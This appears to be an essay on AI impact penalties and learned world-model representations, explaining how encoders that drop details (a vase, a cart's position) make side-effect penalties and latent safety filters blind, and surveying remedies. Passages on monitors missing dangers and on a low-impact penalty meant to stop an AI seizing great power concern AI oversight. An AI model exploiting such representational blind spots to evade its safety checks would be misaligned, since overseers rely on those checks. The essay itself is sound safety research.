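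Tests in specially built rooms can show that a penalty fails, but not how often it would fail in practice. To measure that, researchers would need people to rate the harm of each possible side effect in a sample of ordinary tasks from homes and offices. They would then compare the ratings with the number of options lost. If more harmful side effects usually remove more options, a penalty with no information about values would prevent most harm, even though an agent using it would still lose the ring.

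## Can an agent protect what its representation leaves out?

The room with the ring and the boxes works as a test only if the robot's model records whether each object is intact. Many agents plan with a learned model that drops such details. A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the rest of the agent uses only the code. If the encoder has dropped the vase, a penalty added afterwards may not register damage to it.

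### Two rooms with one code

Let s₁ be the room with a whole vase and s₂ the same room with the vase broken, and suppose that the encoder E gives both the same code. An impact penalty that works on codes compares E(s), the code of the current state, with E(b), the code of the baseline. Since E(s₁) = E(s₂),

d(E(s₂); E(b)) = d(E(s₁); E(b))

for every deviation measure d. Breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty, so no value of the scale β makes the detour worthwhile. Under relative reachability, the robot can still reach every code it could reach before. Under AUP, the auxiliary values depend only on the code, so they don't change either.

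Newer methods have the same limit. *DWM* (2026) predicts how the code would change if the agent did nothing for one step, and attributes the rest of the actual change to the agent. This is close to the stepwise baseline and could serve as an impact measure, but breaking a vase would count as no effect if it left the code unchanged.

The argument assumes that the codes stay the same later. If shards on the floor slow the robot down, the codes eventually differ, and a rollout could reveal the damage. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that when the missing information never affects the codes, no monitor that receives only codes and actions can detect the danger. In their example, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends two metres to either side. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but not the cart's position. In one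 run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another it starts 1.5 metres out, moving towards the edge. The codes are identical throughout, but the first cart leaves the track after 9 seconds and the second after 1.8. The agent's model predicts every code correctly in both runs, so prediction errors give no warning.

A robot can still use one kind of caution, which is to assume that each code stands for the worst state it could represent and refuse any action that would break a vase if one were in the way. But it would then refuse the same action even when the vase is somewhere else.

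### Why designers drop detail

Dropping detail makes learning much easier. Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer, then a leading agent of this kind, to make a simulated cheetah run. Even a half-size model did well against a plain background. Performance was much worse when a video played in the background, but it improved with every increase in model size. This suggests that the video was using up most of the model's capacity.

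The task-informed abstractions method trains two world models side by side, a task model and a distractor model. Each produces an image, and a learned mask blends the two into a reconstruction of the camera image. The task model must also predict the reward. A small network tries to predict the reward from the distractor model's code, and training changes that code until the prediction fails. The distractor model could make it fail by encoding nothing, so another loss term trains the model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. The policy receives only the task model's code.

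The method beat Dreamer on simulated robots with video backgrounds and on a task that involved pushing a block to a goal, where its lead grew with the number of distracting blocks. On three Atari games, it matched or beat strong agents that had trained for twice as long. By the end, the opponent could not predict the reward from the distractor's code any better than by guessing the average reward.

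A vase that affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement belongs in the distractor model. Fu and colleagues expect objects that collide with the robot to stay in the task model, because collisions affect the task, though they switched collisions off in their block-pushing test. This might protect a vase heavy enough to impede the robot, but not a light one. They also note that the agent can't revise what counts as relevant after training, so it couldn't respond if Alice later mentioned the vase.

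Filtering can start even earlier. In *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), the agent darkens parts of the image before encoding it. Training penalises the total area that stays bright, while a second objective, predicting the agent's last action from the change between images, keeps the useful parts visible. This made the agent more robust to distractions than Dreamer's successor. But unlike Fu and colleagues' method, TaskSense has no model of what the policy ignores. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defends filtering in general, on the grounds that every compact representation has to discard something, and for control it recommends discarding detail that is irrelevant to the reward.

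### Side effects in learned planning models

The same difficulty arises in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions using a list of changeable facts called fluents. People used to write the list and the goal together, so the goal covered whatever the model contained. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this no longer holds when the model is learned. Someone who did not build the model may not know which fluents it has, or may never have thought about the vase, and no goal can mention the vase if the model has no fluent for it.

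But a learned model may also include fluents that its users would never have thought of. A planner can then look for the plan that changes the fewest fluents, without anyone specifying which ones matter. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model records which squares are oily, a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few of them. The researchers wrote that model by hand, so the example does not show that learning would produce the oil fluent. They conclude that model learners should record more effects than the goal requires, because safety methods will otherwise be inadequate. They also discuss letting a person choose among several plans. A person who knows about the vase can reject a plan that would break it even if the model has no vase, though people can't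 always spare the effort.

### When every action changes something

Including every feature in the representation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Levinstein point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that anything an AI system does, or fails to do, rearranges particles, and that the differences grow with time. If the representation is detailed enough, a penalty on change therefore applies to every action.

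It can even favour the wrong action. Suppose each step across a carpet bends 100 fibres, and the robot loses β for every feature it changes. The direct route takes six steps and the detour eight, as before.

| Choice | Reward before the penalty | Changes if the model records objects | Changes if it also records fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, breaking the vase | 4 | 1 | 601 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 | 800 |
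| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model records only objects, the robot takes the detour whenever β is above 2. If the model also records fibres, the robot never takes the detour. It breaks the vase when β is below about 0.0067 and stays put when β is higher.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied but coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds in which all the variables have the same values form one cell, and the penalty is

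R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|, with the maximum over all cells.

The variables have to be so diverse that an AI system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The proposal could therefore guard against takeover, but it would do little to protect a vase, because breaking one does not affect variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

The formula also gets weaker as the number of cells grows. With 20 independent variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, every cell has a probability of about one in a million. An AI system that took complete control of one variable would double the probability of half the cells and reduce the rest to zero, so R would be only about one in a million. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a difference of 0.5 for the controlled variable.

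Lindner and colleagues agree that features should not be too fine, but give two reasons why coarse ones may not be enough. Chaotic effects can alter even coarse features such as the weather. An advanced system may also find it useful to refine its own features to predict better, in which case the designer no longer controls how fine they are.

However, a representation's breadth and its level of detail are separate choices, and a single representation will rarely suit both a policy and a side-effect penalty. A policy for carrying coffee needs the exact position of the mug but no information about the next room. The penalty needs to cover the next room too, but only coarsely, for instance by recording whether each object there is whole.

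### A separate representation for the penalty

A designer can therefore give the penalty its own encoder. Similarly, in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues derived the auxiliary reward from an autoencoder trained without the task reward. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes a general code with a mask for each task that selects a smaller part of it, and a penalty could use the unmasked code. Fu and colleagues' distractor model might also work, but their method assumes that the two models' contents evolve independently, which would make it hard to predict that the robot is about to hit the vase.

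The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026). A planner steers a ball through a maze containing a block, which the camera can see and which is in a different place each time. A filter checks each proposed action and brakes if it predicts a collision. The researchers kept the planner fixed and built the filter on three different codes. They set each filter to let through about 2% of all dangerous actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

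| Code the filter reads | Pairs it judges correctly | Block collisions it lets through | Safe actions it refuses | Goals the planner reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels added | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but encoded almost nothing about it. Its filter still met the 2% target because most dangerous actions involved walls, so the overall error rate did not reveal the omission. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, though it hit walls somewhat more often than with the other two.

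This result comes from one maze and one world model, and the filter learned from labelled collisions, whereas an impact penalty needs no labels. It supports using a separate encoder when someone already knows which events are harmful. Someone who doesn't know can't assume that an encoder trained without a reward will keep what matters. The planner's encoder was trained that way, by predicting its own next code and the agent's actions, and it still dropped the block.

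### Training on several tasks, or masking only the reward

Another remedy is to train one encoder on several tasks, in the hope that some of them depend on the vase. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much this adds. The test images showed four relevant quantities and a much more prominent distraction. A model trained to predict a single value recovered 10% of the variation in the four quantities, and one trained to predict all four recovered 77%. The code contained as many of the quantities as there were independent targets, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight did not add a second quantity. Training on ten kitchen tasks would therefore not help the encoder represent a vase in the hall unless the reward in one of them depended on the vase.

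Extra prediction targets are unnecessary when the image makes the relevant quantities obvious. In another of Vakalis's environments, a model that only reconstructed what it observed recovered all four quantities. But in a third, the model's code omitted a quantity, and including it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. A vase that almost never breaks may contribute even less to the loss. Training the model to predict the missing quantity directly restored it to the code, although one of two runs needed ten times the usual weight on that target.

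The weight may also partly explain why adding safety labels did so little in the maze, where the researchers gave them a weight of one. In the cart-and-pole study, Mootz and colleagues gave a weight of ten to recovering the cart's position. Without that term, a typical learned encoder gave nearly the same code to carts whose distances from the centre differed by an estimated 1.6 metres. Adding the term reduced that difference to about 6 centimetres, but the agent imitated the expert equally well either way. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence of what an encoder has kept. The two studies differ in other ways too. For example, the cart's encoder received exact measurements instead of images.

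The designer can also drop features only from the reward, as a relevance mask does, so that the penalty can still use them. This takes the extra capacity that Fu and colleagues wanted to save. A mask on the reward also doesn't add a vase to a representation that never had one.

None of these remedies can recover what the sensors did not record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 85% of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but never failed when it also had an infrared camera. Accuracy alone would have understated the problem, because a classifier using the colour images still labelled 87% of moments correctly, even though those images supplied only about 22% of the information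 needed to tell safe moments from unsafe ones. Training with infrared data helped even when the robot later had only the colour camera, but it also made the robot more conservative.

### One penalty, several encoders

None of these studies applies the same impact penalty to encoders that keep different amounts of detail, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could put a robot with a camera in simulated rooms full of breakable objects and train one encoder on the task reward alone, one on the rewards of several tasks, one on reconstructing the whole image, and one on safety labels. A fifth version would have no encoder and would compute the penalty from the simulator's full state. For each version, they would increase the penalty's scale until the robot's task reward fell to 90% of what it earned without the penalty, then count the broken objects from the simulator's records. Pairs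 of scenes like those in the maze would show whether a failure came from the encoder's output or from the penalty.

If the encoder argument is right, a penalty computed from the code trained on the task reward alone should protect almost none of the objects, whatever the penalty's scale. If Armstrong and Levinstein are right about detail, the penalty computed from every detail should also do badly, because the robot would give up its 10% of task reward to avoid trivial changes. The result for the reconstructing encoder is the hardest to predict. If it protects most of the objects, designers can restore caution without deciding beforehand what matters. If only the encoder trained on safety labels protects them, someone has to identify the harms before training begins.
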